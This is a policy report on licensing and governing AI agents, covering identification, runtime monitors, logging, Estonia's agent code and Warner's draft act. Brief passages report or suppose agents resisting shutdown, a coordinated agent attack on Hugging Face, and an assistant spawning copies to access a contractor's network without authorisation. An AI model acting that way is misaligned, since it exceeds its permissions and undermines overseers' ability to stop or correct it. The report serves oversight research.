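# Properties of AI agents that determine whether authorisation and licensing can govern them

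## What a licence needs from the agent it governs

Licensing is a form of regulation that requires people or organisations to get permission from a public body, or a body acting on its behalf, before they carry on an activity. Doctors, pilots and banks work under licences. A licence typically names its holder, limits what the holder may do, sets conditions and expires, and the licensor can withdraw it sooner. Economists, lawyers and computer scientists have begun to ask whether licensing could also govern AI agents, which are software systems that pursue goals with little supervision.

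A medical board can enforce a surgeon's licence because the surgeon has a name, a record, a place of work and something to lose. Some AI agents have rough counterparts to these properties, and others have none.

### Agents and deployers

An AI agent is a system that receives a goal, then chooses and carries out its own steps towards it, using tools or other systems. Definitions vary, and *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven of them. The oldest, from a 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which would include a thermostat. Newer definitions add planning over many steps. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) contrasts language models as "copilots", which produce content on request, with agents as "autopilots", which act.

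*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) draws the most useful distinction for licensing, between goal autonomy, which the human keeps, and solution autonomy, which the agent gets. The human tells the agent what to achieve, and the agent works out how. A licensor therefore cannot simply approve a list of steps, because the agent has not yet chosen them.

The deployer is the person or organisation that puts an agent to work and can be held accountable for it. The EU's AI Act uses the word in much the same sense. Reed and colleagues call this party the "user" and use "deployer" for the intermediary firms that adapt a developer's model to a particular use.

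Two hypothetical agents show how widely the cases differ. In the first case, a city's electricity utility runs an agent that allocates power among districts when supply runs short. The grid agent reads meters, forecasts demand and sends switching commands. The utility is the deployer, and the agent's decisions affect the city's residents. In the second, a private person downloads the weights of an open model (the numbers that make up the trained system) and uses it to run a personal assistant on a home computer, with access to email, a calendar and a bank account. Users can download such models whole and modify them as they please (Hadfield and Koh, 2025, *An Economy of AI Agents*). This person both owns and deploys the agent, and no company hosts the model.

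### Three things called authorisation

People use "authorisation" for three different acts, and an agent can have any one of them without the others.

A licence to operate is permission that an agent needs from a public or delegated body before it may run at all. The licence is conditional and time-limited, and its scope is the set of actions, resources and circumstances it covers. A runtime permission is a technical check that allows or refuses a single action when the agent attempts it. For instance, software between the grid agent and the switches could refuse any command that would disconnect a hospital. Participatory authorisation is permission that the people affected by the agent give, renew or withdraw.

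The home assistant probably has some runtime permissions, because its owner clicked a button to let it read the mail. It has no licence, and the strangers who receive its emails never agreed to anything.

*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes a mathematical model that combines all three. Affected people contribute for or against the agent, under a rule that gives broad support more weight than wealth. A favourable result produces a signed licence that specifies the model's identity, a computation budget, a time window and a policy. A governor on the chip checks each run of the model against the remaining budget, and the device halts when the budget or the time window runs out.

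A licence enforced by a computation budget on the chip is attractive because nobody has to catch the agent and punish it. The hardware for this exists only as prototypes, though, and the check on the chip counts computation. A budget cannot replace a permission check on the actions themselves, because a command that cuts off a hospital may use the same amount of computation as one that dims a car park.

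### The licence as a sequence of steps

Suppose the city wants to license its grid agent. The licensor first has to identify the agent by its model, tools and deployer. The licensor then assesses the agent, perhaps in simulated shortages, to predict how it will behave, and uses that prediction to set the licence's scope. The scope might allow the agent to shift load between districts but not to disconnect hospitals or trade on the power market.

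While the agent runs, a meter tracks and caps its use of some resource it needs, such as computation, running time or tool calls, and someone monitors what it does. When the licence period ends, or when a district complains, an adjudicator has to decide whether the agent caused harm. The licensor then renews the licence, narrows it or stops the agent.

Each step rests on a property that the agent, or the set-up around it, may lack.

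| Step | Property it needs | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Name the agent | Identity: a stable link from the running system to a model version and a deployer | The licence attaches to nothing in particular, and a copy or successor can run under it |
| Assess it | Predictability: behaviour in tests carries over to use and survives updates | The assessment describes a system that no longer exists |
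| Set its scope | Confinement: every action with outside effects passes a check that can refuse it | The scope is only a request |
| Measure its use | Metering: the agent depends on a resource that someone can count and cap | The cap does not bind, or it binds on something unrelated to harm |
| Watch its actions | Observability: an outside party can learn what the agent did, in what order and for whom | Breaches stay hidden, or surface when nobody can reconstruct them |
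| Judge the results | Provable and reversible harm: someone can establish the damage and undo it | No finding supports a sanction, or the finding comes too late to help |
| Renew or stop | Stoppability: someone other than the agent can end its operation | Expiry changes an entry in a register, and the agent keeps running |

The home assistant has problems from the first row of the table onward. Nobody has registered it, its owner can alter the model overnight, and any log is stored on the owner's disk. The licensor can't switch it off, although the owner can.

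### Why ask for permission in advance?

The alternative to a licence is to let people deploy what they like and make them pay for the harm. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four considerations that bear on the choice between liability and prior regulation:

- whether the authority or the private parties know more about the risk;
- whether the parties could pay in full for the harm they do;
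- whether they would face a suit at all;
- what each system costs to administer.

Liability deters harm because those who cause it expect to pay. It deters less when the party at fault has few assets or is hard to find, which strengthens the case for regulating in advance. That case is weaker when private parties know more than the regulator, since an ill-informed regulator will set the wrong conditions.

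The city's utility is easy to find and has substantial assets, although a long blackout could cost more than the utility owns. The home assistant's owner may have little money, and a stranger the assistant defrauds may never learn who owns it. Judged by ability to pay and exposure to suit, the case for prior control is therefore strongest for the home assistant, which a licensor is least able to control. The licensor has no clear advantage in knowledge in either case. Reed and colleagues found that the UK regulators they reviewed had produced only research papers and consultations on guidance for autonomous AI.

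A regime can also combine the two instruments. Chandra and colleagues propose capping a deployer's liability at the amount of a bond posted in advance if it stays within the authorised limits, and leaving its liability uncapped if it exceeds them.

Hadfield and Koh suggest that markets may need a digital version of occupational licensing, because general-purpose agents behave unpredictably and contracts control them poorly. Liability also leaves a gap, since few legal regimes hold people liable for actions they could neither foresee nor avoid. Agents that work in law, finance or critical infrastructure would need specialised training, and might have to operate only on approved platforms where others can monitor them. Hadfield and Koh leave open whether public or private bodies should issue the licences.

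The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 already does something close to this for cars. Reed and colleagues note that it sets up certification for autonomous vehicles and their operators, including what is in effect a driving test for the vehicle. They also warn that such schemes are specific to one activity and hard to generalise from. The grid agent could reasonably be tested this way, since engineers know what competent allocation looks like. It is much less clear what an examiner should test in an assistant that answers mail, books flights and moves money.

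An occupational licence also works partly by threat, since the prospect of losing it can deter a human agent from misconduct. Kolt doubts that penalties would work as well on AI agents. An AI agent does not by default value money or freedom, so fines and bans would not deter it. Engineers could try to build in such values, but an agent that guards its own resources has a conflict of interest with the people it works for, and one that values its freedom has a reason to resist shutdown. Termination is also difficult to use as a penalty, because it may be very disruptive where much depends on the agent, and a capable agent might resist it.

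Kolt is also pessimistic about monitoring. Agents may work too fast, and in too many copies, for people to follow. Some of their work, such as business decisions, is hard to evaluate even with a full record. Other AI agents could monitor them, but they share the same weaknesses. Monitoring also only identifies problems, so someone still has to prevent or punish them.

The objection about penalties is weaker than it looks, because a licensor can fine the deployer, and a utility cares about money. The objection about termination is harder to answer. If the utility has dismissed its human dispatchers, a regulator can't stop the grid agent without also stopping the allocation of power, and everyone involved will know this when the licence comes up for renewal.

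### Which properties matter

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade agents on four dimensions, each from 0 to 5.

| Dimension | Lowest grade | Highest grade | What it decides for oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acts only as its principal dictates | Performs all tasks without oversight | How closely someone must supervise: periodic review near the bottom, continuous monitoring with an override near the top |
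| Efficacy | Observes and changes nothing | Has comprehensive control of a physical environment | How much risk the agent poses, and so how strong the safeguards must be |
| Goal complexity | Has no goal | Generates its own goals without limit | How hard it is to verify that the agent pursues what its principal intended |
| Generality | Performs no task | Performs every human cognitive task | Whether rules for one sector are enough |

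Efficacy combines the size of an agent's effects with the kind of environment it acts in: simulated, mediated (it affects the world only through people) or physical. A small effect in a physical environment gets the same grade, 3, as an intermediate effect in a mediated one. An assistant that pays bills from a bank account fits none of these environments well, because it needs no human intermediary and touches no physical object.

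On a rough reading of these scales, the grid agent resembles the Waymo self-driving car, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel graded 4 for autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity, and 2 for generality. The home assistant is closer to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, a 2024 model that they graded 3 for autonomy, efficacy and generality, and 4 for goal complexity. By these grades the grid agent needs heavier oversight than the home assistant, but it is also much easier to oversee. The four dimensions track how much supervision an agent needs, not whether a supervisor can reach it. The grades can also change when an agent is given a new tool or moved to a new setting, even if the underlying model stays the same, so Kasirzadeh and Gabriel see a case for reappraising each deployment regularly.

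Chandra and colleagues ask more directly which agents their scheme could govern. An agent fits to the degree that it meets seven conditions:

1. A bounded, identifiable community has a stake in it, so that everyone knows who may take part.
2. Its impact is consequential but reversible; where harm could be catastrophic or permanent, safety limits must override any vote.
3. Its operation scales with computation, so that a budget is a real lever.
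4. People genuinely disagree about it, with some who gain and some who lose.
5. Its outcomes are attestable: someone can credibly establish afterwards what happened.
6. It operates repeatedly, so that one period of authorisation can follow another.
7. The community has the standing to authorise it at all.

They rate grid allocation a strong fit and personal assistants a poor one, because an assistant serves a single principal and so there is no collective to consult.

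This list is for participatory authorisation, and an ordinary licence needs less. A regulator can license taxi drivers even if nobody opposes them and the public they serve is open-ended. Reversible impact, a resource worth capping and provable outcomes matter whoever issues the licence. The list omits identity and predictability, which a licence also needs, because the design takes them as given. Hardware evidence establishes which model ran, and an outside assessment sets a safety ceiling, which is a limit on the agent's resources that no vote or payment can raise. The vote can't correct errors in that assessment.

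Regulators impose duties on the assumption that the regulated party can foresee and control the risks of its activity. Reed and colleagues, following the legal scholars Fraser and Suzor, hold that accountability is coherent only when one party has that knowledge and control at the same time. Solution autonomy weakens both. The deployer cannot foresee steps that the agent has yet to choose, and the agent's account of its own reasoning may not be true. The guardrails meant to control the agent may also fail, and Reed and colleagues cite a July 2026 press report about an OpenAI agent that hacked another company's platform.

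The remaining knowledge is split along the supply chain. The developer knows the model's failure modes but not how people will use it, while the firm at the end of the chain knows that use but may never hear of the failure modes, often because its suppliers treat them as confidential.

The law can hold the deployer responsible anyway, and sometimes does. When the Dutch tax authority's scoring system marked thousands of benefit applicants as suspected fraudsters, the authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected the argument. Reed and colleagues accept that the deployer should remain primarily responsible, but note that regulators' guidance and enforcement policies tend to soften strict duties into something like due diligence, so what the deployer could foresee matters again. The risk of blame also discourages deployers from monitoring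 their agents closely, because the records could be used as evidence against them. A licence could at least make keeping those records a condition of running the agent.

The city could go further and require the utility to obtain from its suppliers what they know about the model's failures. No such arrangement is available for the home assistant. Its owner can switch it off at any moment but knows little about what the model might do. The developer knows more about what the model might do, but it gave up control when it released the weights and doesn't know who the owner is.

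## Identifying an agent and who answers for it

A licensor has to know how many things it has licensed. A taxi authority can count drivers and cars, and an inspector can check a driver's face against the licence photograph. AI agents have no bodies to count, and a deployer can run many copies of one model at once. A copy can also start further copies to help with part of a task. The instructions, memory and tools that shape an agent's behaviour can change while its name stays the same.

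*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the problem with a story set in 2030. A householder lets an assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model, and sends out a cluster of small open-source agents to examine the router and nearby access points. Three months later the FBI calls, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without authorisation. The small agents no longer exist. The agent that approved the connection gave only a model name and a build number, and nobody claims that agent. The assistant and its copies could count as one agent or as eighteen, and the small agents could count as actors or as tools of the others.

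Swarms of this size already exist. Arbel and colleagues cite Kimi K2.5, a model whose makers say it can direct up to 100 sub-agents. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to a report by the research organisation METR, summarised in the ERR News article *AI agents will not get Estonian ID codes*, 1,200 agents worked together and 700 of them joined the attack. The agent that set up their message board named itself PHASEONE10841. The attack has one culprit if agents are counted by deployer and 700 if they are counted by running copy.

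### Forty instances and one update

Suppose the city's utility runs forty instances, or running copies, of its grid agent, one for each district. All forty use the same model, prompt and tools. During a shortage, the developer releases a new version of the model. Twenty-five instances restart on the new version, while the other fifteen finish their work on the old one. How many licences does the utility need?

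| What the licence attaches to | Licences before the update | Licences after it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 1 | 2, if each version counts separately | It covers everyone else who uses the same model, for any purpose |
| The configured system (model, prompt and tools) | 1 | 2 | Someone must decide which changes make a new system |
| The instance | 40 | 65 issued, 40 in use | The licensor must issue 25 licences during a shortage |
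| The deployer | 1 | 1 | It stays valid if the utility switches to a completely different agent |

Counting by instance requires even more licences when instances start sub-agents. If each of the utility's forty instances starts two sub-agents to forecast demand, the utility needs another eighty licences, perhaps for a few minutes each. The count by configured system depends on what belongs to the configuration. If each instance keeps notes on its own district, and those notes are part of the configuration, the utility has forty different systems within the hour, and each becomes a new system whenever it writes another note.

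Road traffic law avoids this choice by approving the type of car, registering each vehicle and licensing the driver. A grid licence could work the same way. The utility would hold the licence, which would name one configured system, and would record a serial number for each instance without asking permission. After the update, the licensor would only have to decide whether the new version needs a fresh assessment. If an instance later cut off a district, the serial numbers would help identify which of the forty was responsible.

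A statute would have to specify what counts as one agent, because common definitions don't. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) use the term for a single system, for a copy that an agent makes of itself and for a group of agents acting together. By that definition, the utility runs both forty agents and one agent.

### A human owner or a legal entity

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two purposes of identification. "Thin" identification ties each action of an AI to a human principal, much as banks must know who their customers are. "Thick" identification sorts the AIs themselves into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can penalise the one that misbehaved.

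A licence held by the deployer mostly needs thin identification. Arbel and colleagues argue that this will not be enough as agents run for longer under looser supervision, because they will make many decisions that no human reviews. Fining an owner who couldn't have prevented the harm changes little. Arbel and colleagues also want the law to act on AIs directly, by confiscating their assets and granting or denying them licences.

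They propose the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued in its own name. Each of its official acts would need a digital certificate unique to the company, and an act without one would not legally count as the company's. The human owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass narrower permissions to subordinate AIs. Because the law would require identifiable human owners, every certified act would be traceable to a person, who could be liable for harm they could reasonably have averted.

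The argument that A-corps would also provide thick identity is economic:

1. Whatever an agent's goal is, it needs resources such as money, energy and above all computation.
2. The A-corp holds those resources, so its AI managers have a reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals, and to audit the rest.
3. Companies that do this badly lose their resources and fail.
4. The survivors behave like single agents with coherent goals. Damages would set those goals back, so the AIs in charge take precautions.

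Nobody then has to decide whether eighteen copies are one agent or eighteen, because the company is the unit that the law counts.

Kolt doubts that penalties would deter agents. The A-corp argument is that they would, because an agent values money, which it needs to do anything else. But the A-corp then relies on agents that guard their own resources, which is the conflict of interest Kolt warned about. Selection is also slow, since a badly run company fails only after it has done damage. And an owner could put a risky agent into a company with hardly any assets, which brings back Shavell's problem of parties who can't pay for the harm they do. A minimum capital requirement or compulsory insurance would help.

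An agent will present its certificate to get something from a counterparty, such as a loan or a contract, but an agent that secretly connects to a neighbour's wireless network has no reason to identify itself. In the 2030 story, certificates would have exposed the culprit only if the network had refused connections without one. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption will be insufficient, and they turn to legal mandates.

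Blycha and colleagues' Autonomy Under Law Architecture would register each AI system as a legal object, not a legal person, and tie it to one or more identified legal persons. Each entry has machine-readable legal terms attached, which software evaluates as the agent acts. This design is closer to existing law than the A-corp is. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The design also seems to suit the grid agent better, because the utility already exists, has assets and can hold a licence. The A-corp is more useful where no human supervises the agent closely enough to be blamed.

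### How an agent identifier works

Both proposals depend on a way to check that an agent is the one it claims to be. A name or number can't do this alone, because anyone can copy it. The usual solution is a pair of cryptographic keys. The agent's side keeps one key secret and signs messages with it, and anyone can check the signatures with the matching public key.

For the grid agent, the procedure could run as follows:

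1. **Issue.** The utility proves its own identity to an issuer, which might be a public registry or an approved private company. The issuer signs a certificate that lists the agent's code, its public key, the responsible person, the configured system, the permitted actions and an expiry date.
2. **Check.** The agent contacts a substation. The substation's software sends back a random number, and the agent signs it with the private key. The software verifies that signature, then the issuer's signature on the certificate, and then whether the certificate covers the command.
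3. **Delegate.** Each of the forty instances gets its own key and a certificate that derives from the utility's main one. A helper can get a still narrower certificate that lasts ten minutes.
4. **Revoke.** The issuer publishes the codes it has cancelled, and counterparties consult the list. Alternatively it issues certificates that last an hour and stops renewing them, which leaves a bad agent with up to an hour of valid credentials.

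If all forty instances shared one key, a signature could not show which of them acted, and the issuer could not revoke one without revoking all of them.

The random number distinguishes authentication from mere registration. Without that step, a fraudster's agent could quote the utility's registered code, and a check of the register would show that the code belongs to the utility, making the fraudster look more trustworthy.

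A valid signature proves only that the signer had the key. The home assistant's owner could register it, then replace the model and keep using the same key. To connect the key to a particular model, the issuer would need evidence from the hardware about what is running. The issuer can revoke the certificate to tell others to stop trusting the agent, but this doesn't stop the program. On a home computer, the assistant could still do anything that doesn't require a certificate.

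Much of the technology for identifying agents already exists. Blycha and colleagues list OAuth 2.1, a standard for giving software limited access to an account; SPIFFE, which gives running programs verifiable identities; and Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, which companies use to manage agents. They argue that such tools can show that an agent exists and had technical permission to act. The tools cannot establish who is legally responsible for the agent, or whether the person who granted the permission had the authority to do so. An employee at the utility could give an agent a valid key without having that authority. A licensing register would therefore have to verify the registrant's legal authority as well as the keys.

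### Estonia's agent code

In June 2026 Estonia's Prime Minister, Kristen Michal, endorsed a plan to give AI agents official identities, according to *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* (ERR News, 2026). Estonia is a good place to test this because its residents already use state-backed digital identities to deal with the government. An agent acting for a person or a company would get limited powers, such as permission only to view data, to prepare a document, or to act within a financial limit. People would no longer have to give an assistant access to everything they can access themselves.

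ERR News reports in *Experts consider Estonia's plan to register AI agents dangerous* that one Estonian e-resident has described using Claude, Anthropic's AI system, to deal with the tax board and manage bank accounts. He only occasionally enters the codes that confirm his identity.

The bill that followed was narrower than the June plan. The minister of economic affairs, Liina Vahtras, stressed that agents would not get identities of their own. A person would register an additional "agent code" for themselves, to separate what they do from what a machine does for them. A central database would let others check which agent acts for whom. The drafters first meant to admit companies and allow several agents per person, but under the bill only private individuals could register at the start, with one agent each.

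This gives Estonia thin identification but very little thick identification. The code leads to a person, whatever software that person runs, so counting registrations means counting people. The home assistant could get a code and keep it through any change of model. The grid agent could not get one, because its deployer is a company. This design may be sensible for a first trial in government portals, but a licensor couldn't use the code to tell an assessed agent from an unassessed one.

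Reviewers had twelve days to comment on the bill, and practitioners, state bodies and lawyers criticised it, according to Äripäev's *Vahtras tahab AI-agentide eelnõuga kiiresti edasi liikuda, kriitikud tõmbavad pidurit* (2026). ERR News reported that only the Government Office, and no ministry, approved it by the deadline. The most detailed known criticism came from Cybernetica, a company that helped build the country's e-government systems. In eleven pages of comments, it called the text deficient and contradictory and said adopting it would be dangerous.

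Arne Ansper, Cybernetica's development manager, said that registering an agent achieves nothing unless the agent also gets a tool for authentication and signing as strong as the ones people use. Estonians prove who they are with an ID card and PIN codes, or with the mobile equivalents. If the agent's tool were weaker and people gave the agent all their authorisations, he said, security would fall across the whole system. He also objected that the drafters had finished the law before anyone had designed the technology.

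Vahtras replied that technical work was proceeding in parallel and that laws often hold innovation back, so it made sense to change the law early. Registration would be voluntary. If the technical group found that agents couldn't have their own means of authentication and signing, nothing would happen and the law would do no harm.

Her reply covers the case in which Estonia builds no tool, but Ansper's main worry was a weak tool, which would do harm because people would use it. Matching the ID card is also hard for software, because the card is a physical object and its owner enters the PIN, whereas an agent that works unattended needs a key it can use without a human present. An intruder who controls the agent can use the key too. Dedicated hardware can stop the intruder from copying the key, but it can't distinguish a legitimate request from one from a hijacked agent. Spending limits and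 a human signature for large transactions would reduce the damage, and the June plan was right to include limits of this kind.

There was a separate dispute about responsibility. ERR reported that under the initiative, the person would remain responsible for the agent's actions. The Estonian Association of Information Technology and Telecommunications supported this but did not think the bill ensured it. Its president, Ats Albre, gave the example of a business owner whose agent submits data to the statistics office, and said it was not clear enough who would be responsible for what.

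The government hoped to get the bill to parliament, the Riigikogu, by early November. *Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) reported that the cabinet approved it on 12 November 2026 as an amendment to the Public Information Act. Parliament still had to decide on it. Vahtras had planned further revisions after the consultation, so the approved text may differ from the one Cybernetica reviewed. Criticism continued, and some opponents called the plan a PR stunt, according to *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (Деловые ведомости, 2026).

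### Registering the product in the United States

Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act, which he released for discussion on 29 June 2026, starts from consumer protection. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, explains that the draft would require online platforms with at least 50 million US customers or subscribers to open an interface to agents that users choose. A shopper on Amazon could then use her own agent instead of Amazon's.

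The draft calls such a program a "custodial user agent". To qualify, it must have a user's express authorisation to deal with a large platform on that user's behalf in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable" manner. This definition includes much of what a licence needs, since it excludes agents that have no defined scope or whose users can't withdraw permission.

The agent's provider would have to register it with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, before the agent could represent anyone. The provider would owe duties to the user, including keeping real-time records of the agent's actions and not letting the agent work against the user's interests. Independent bodies could certify compliance. In a case against the provider, a certificate would create a presumption in the agent's favour, which the other side could rebut.

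| | Estonia's agent code | Warner's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who registers | A private individual | The agent's provider |
| What the entry identifies | The person behind the agent | The agent as a product |
| Is registration compulsory? | No | Yes, before the agent may represent a user |
| Where it applies | Public and private information systems | Large online platforms |

The American entry would show which product is acting, and a certifier could examine that product once for a million users. The Estonian entry would show whose agent it is. A licence for a widely used assistant would need both facts, and one certificate could include them.

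The draft bars a custodial user agent from delegating authority to "another agent" without express and revocable permission, but applying this duty requires deciding how to count agents. A shopping agent that starts five copies of itself to compare prices has delegated five times if each copy counts as another agent, and not at all otherwise. The home assistant raises a different problem, because its owner may be her own provider and would then have to register with a federal agency before her assistant could buy groceries on a large platform.

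Goodman thinks the conditions for the Act are not yet in place, and that this is probably why Warner released it only for discussion. She doubts that even willing providers can fully control their agents, and thinks checking an agent's loyalty is a very hard technical problem. Registration doesn't solve that problem, but an injured user can use it to find out whom to sue.

### Privacy

A register that connects agents to people also creates a record about those people. If an assistant uses the same code everywhere, a pharmacy, a bank and an employer can compare their logs and find that they are dealing with the same person. Each query to a central database also shows which service dealt with whose agent, and when. People now do many things online without giving their names, such as reading about an illness or contacting a journalist, and they may soon do them through agents. Estonia's Data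 Protection Inspectorate was among the bill's critics.

Vahtras points out that registration is optional, which answers some of this, but only while services accept agents without a code. Once banks and shops require one, people can refuse only by giving up agents. The concern is weaker for government portals, because the tax office already knows who is filing the return and the code adds only the fact that a machine did the work. Giving the agent limited powers can even improve privacy there, since the alternative is to give it the owner's full credentials and access to all the owner's data.

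That reply doesn't cover settings where people are anonymous today. Arbel and colleagues compare thin identification to the rules that make banks identify their customers, but those rules apply to financial dealings, not to everything a person reads or writes.

Cryptography allows a compromise. The issuer can give an agent a different code for each service, so that the pharmacy and the bank can't match their records. It can then keep the link between the codes and the owner sealed until a court orders its release. With short-lived certificates, the services also don't have to query a central database each time. The issuer still knows every link, which makes it a target for thieves and governments, and an owner has to trust it. But a stranger whom the home assistant defrauds could take the code from the message to a court and learn the owner's name, provided that she had insisted on a code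 before she replied.

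## Observing actions and confining them to an authorised scope

A certificate shows a substation which agent is calling and what that agent may do. It doesn't show what the agent did an hour ago or stop it from acting through another channel. Tracking the agent's past actions requires observability, and blocking unauthorised ones requires mediation, a check that can refuse an action before it has outside effects.

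An agent's actions can be observable without being confined to an authorised scope, and the reverse is also possible. If the grid agent sends its commands straight to the substations, which report back to the utility every evening, the utility sees every command but cannot refuse any of them. If the substations instead reject any command that would cut off a hospital, but keep no record of doing so, the hospitals are safe, but a licensor deciding whether to renew the licence would not know that the agent had tried to disconnect one nine times in the past week.

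### What a usable record contains

Software can check an agent's action before it happens or afterwards. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, whose company Kyvvu builds such software, prefer the earlier check in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026), because checking a log afterwards can only raise an alarm. They accept the later check as a fallback for agents that run on another company's service, where the deployer may get logs but be unable to intercept actions.

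A log of effects also leaves out why the system allowed an action. Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, a description of a commercial control system, proposes recording each decision together with the action, the version of the rules, the state of the system and the outcome. Kaptein and colleagues would add the steps that led up to the action. For the grid agent, one entry might look like this:

| Field | Example |
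|---|---|
| Agent | Instance 17 of the grid agent, with the version of its model, prompt and tools |
| Acting for | The utility's dispatch desk |
| Steps so far | Read the meters; read the register of households with medical equipment |
| Proposed action | Email a repair contractor outside the utility |
| Wider state | No other instance has opened the register today |
| Rules in force | Version 12 |
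| Decision | Refused |

An auditor can use an entry like this to apply version 12 of the rules to the same inputs and check whether the result is the same. Kaptein and colleagues insist on deterministic rules for this reason. If a second language model checked each action instead, it might block an email on Monday and allow the same email on Tuesday, and nobody could later establish which decision was correct.

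The people who keep the record must also be unable to alter it unnoticed, since a utility under investigation, for example, has a motive to edit its logs. In Fatmi's design, each entry contains a code computed from the previous entry, so an entry that is changed later no longer matches the code in the next one. The utility could still rewrite the entire log and recompute the codes, but the licensor could detect this if the utility had to send it the latest code every hour.

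A detailed record creates a privacy problem too, because it holds copies of the data it is supposed to protect. Kaptein and colleagues suggest two tiers of access. Auditors would have broad access to decisions and types of action, while the contents of emails and files would be kept under stricter control and used only to investigate incidents.

A log can include every step an agent takes and still omit important actions if each step covers too much. For example, if an agent writes and runs a script that opens a database and contacts three servers, the log may record only "run script". The log also has to record what the script does.

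### Breaches that lie in a sequence

The utility's register lists households that depend on equipment such as ventilators. The grid agent has to read the register so that it doesn't cut off power to these homes. It also has to email outside contractors when a line needs repair. Both actions are within its scope. But if the agent reads the register and then emails a contractor, the names and illnesses of several hundred people may leave the utility. Someone who inspected either action alone would find nothing wrong.

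Kaptein and colleagues use a similar pair, a database read followed by an external email, to argue that rules for agents must apply to paths. They write each rule $j$ as a function:

$$\pi_j(A, P_i, s^*, \Sigma) \rightarrow [0,1]$$

$A$ is the agent's identity, with registered facts such as its purpose and owner. $P_i$ is the path so far, which records the type, input and output of each of the $i$ steps the agent has completed. $s^*$ is the action the agent proposes to take next. $\Sigma$ is the state of the wider organisation, such as which other agents have opened which files. The result is the probability that the proposed action would break the rule.

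One example rule deals with leaks. Every data source gets a sensitivity label, and the rule tracks the highest label the agent has touched. If the agent then tries to send something outside, the score is that label divided by the top of the scale. For example, if the agent has read the register, which has a label of 4 out of 5, any email it then sends outside scores 0.8. The utility decides what to do with the score. It might allow actions that score below 0.3, require human approval for those up to 0.7 and block the rest.

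Ordinary access control, which gives each user or program a list of permitted types of action, is a special case of this function:

$$\pi_{\text{access}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the type of } s^* \text{ is on the list for } A \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This formula leaves out the path, the content of the action and the state of the organisation. The grid agent has permission to read the register and to send email, so both actions score 0, whichever order it takes them in. The utility could remove one of these permissions, but then the agent could no longer do half its job.

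An instruction in the agent's prompt, such as "never email anyone after reading the register", makes a breach less likely but doesn't confine the agent's actions to an authorised scope, because nothing blocks the email if the agent tries to send it.

The organisational state $\Sigma$ matters because the utility runs forty instances. Instance 12 could read the register and pass a summary to instance 30, which then emails the contractor. Instance 30's own path does not include reading the register, so only a monitor that follows both instances can detect the breach.

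When several rules apply to one action, Kaptein and colleagues combine the scores into the probability that the action breaks at least one of them:

$$v_i = 1 - \prod_j (1 - \pi_j)$$

Kaptein and colleagues warn that this formula can lead the monitor to stop an action that no single rule would stop. If twenty rules each return a score of 0.05, the combined score is about 0.64. The formula also treats the rules as independent, while in practice several may react to the same feature of an action. The individual scores aren't probabilities yet either, so a label of 4 out of 5 doesn't mean that 80% of such emails leak something. Calibrating the scores would require many recorded paths in which people had marked the actual violations, and Kaptein and colleagues say that such data don't exist at the necessary scale.

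A licensor does not need the probabilities. Most of the rules that Kaptein and colleagues list are binary, and a binary rule that depends on the agent's earlier actions can do much more than access control. For example, a rule could require human approval for any outside email sent after the agent has read sensitive data. The reviewer would need to see that the agent had read the data, since the email alone might look harmless.

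### What a monitor can enforce by halting an agent

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that watch a program's steps and halt the program when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor doesn't know what the program will do later, or what it would have done in other circumstances. Schneider proved that it can therefore enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions:

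1. Each run is acceptable or unacceptable by itself, without comparison with other runs.
2. Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can repair it.
3. Every run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call such rules safety properties. Each of them requires that some particular bad thing never happens.

In one of Schneider's examples, which is very close to the register problem, a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states. It starts in "no file read", where it allows everything. When the program reads a file, the monitor moves to "file read", where it allows everything except sending. One bit of memory is enough for this, so the monitor doesn't have to store the path.

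Some rules that a city might want in the grid agent's licence fail Schneider's conditions, and one meets them but is unenforceable anyway:

| Rule | Can a monitor enforce it by halting the agent? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Never disconnect a hospital | Yes | The monitor stops the agent before the command goes out |
| Send no outside email after reading the register | Yes | The path so far settles whether an email is allowed |
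| Restore power to every district eventually | No | However long an outage has lasted, power could still return, so the breach never has a definite moment |
| Leave no district without power for more than four hours | No | The breach has a definite moment, but halting the agent doesn't stop the clock |
| Do not let a district's average income affect its share | No | One run doesn't show what the agent would have done if incomes had been different |

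Residents probably care most about the last three rules. These may still be enforceable, but they need something other than a monitor that halts the agent. The utility could keep a simple backup controller that restores power after three and a half hours, which adds an action instead of blocking one. An assessor could test the income rule by running the agent many times in simulation with different incomes and comparing the results.

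The rule about outside email is enforceable, but it is stricter than the utility needs. The utility only wants to keep the register's contents from getting out, and an email about a broken transformer would be harmless. A rule against only leaking the register's contents would have the same problem as the income rule, because whether information flows from the register to an email depends on whether the email would have been different if the register had been different. Schneider notes that monitors which claim to prevent information flow enforce a stricter rule that guarantees it doesn't happen. Stricter rules also block harmless actions, and the strictest, which forbids everything, is always enforceable but useless.

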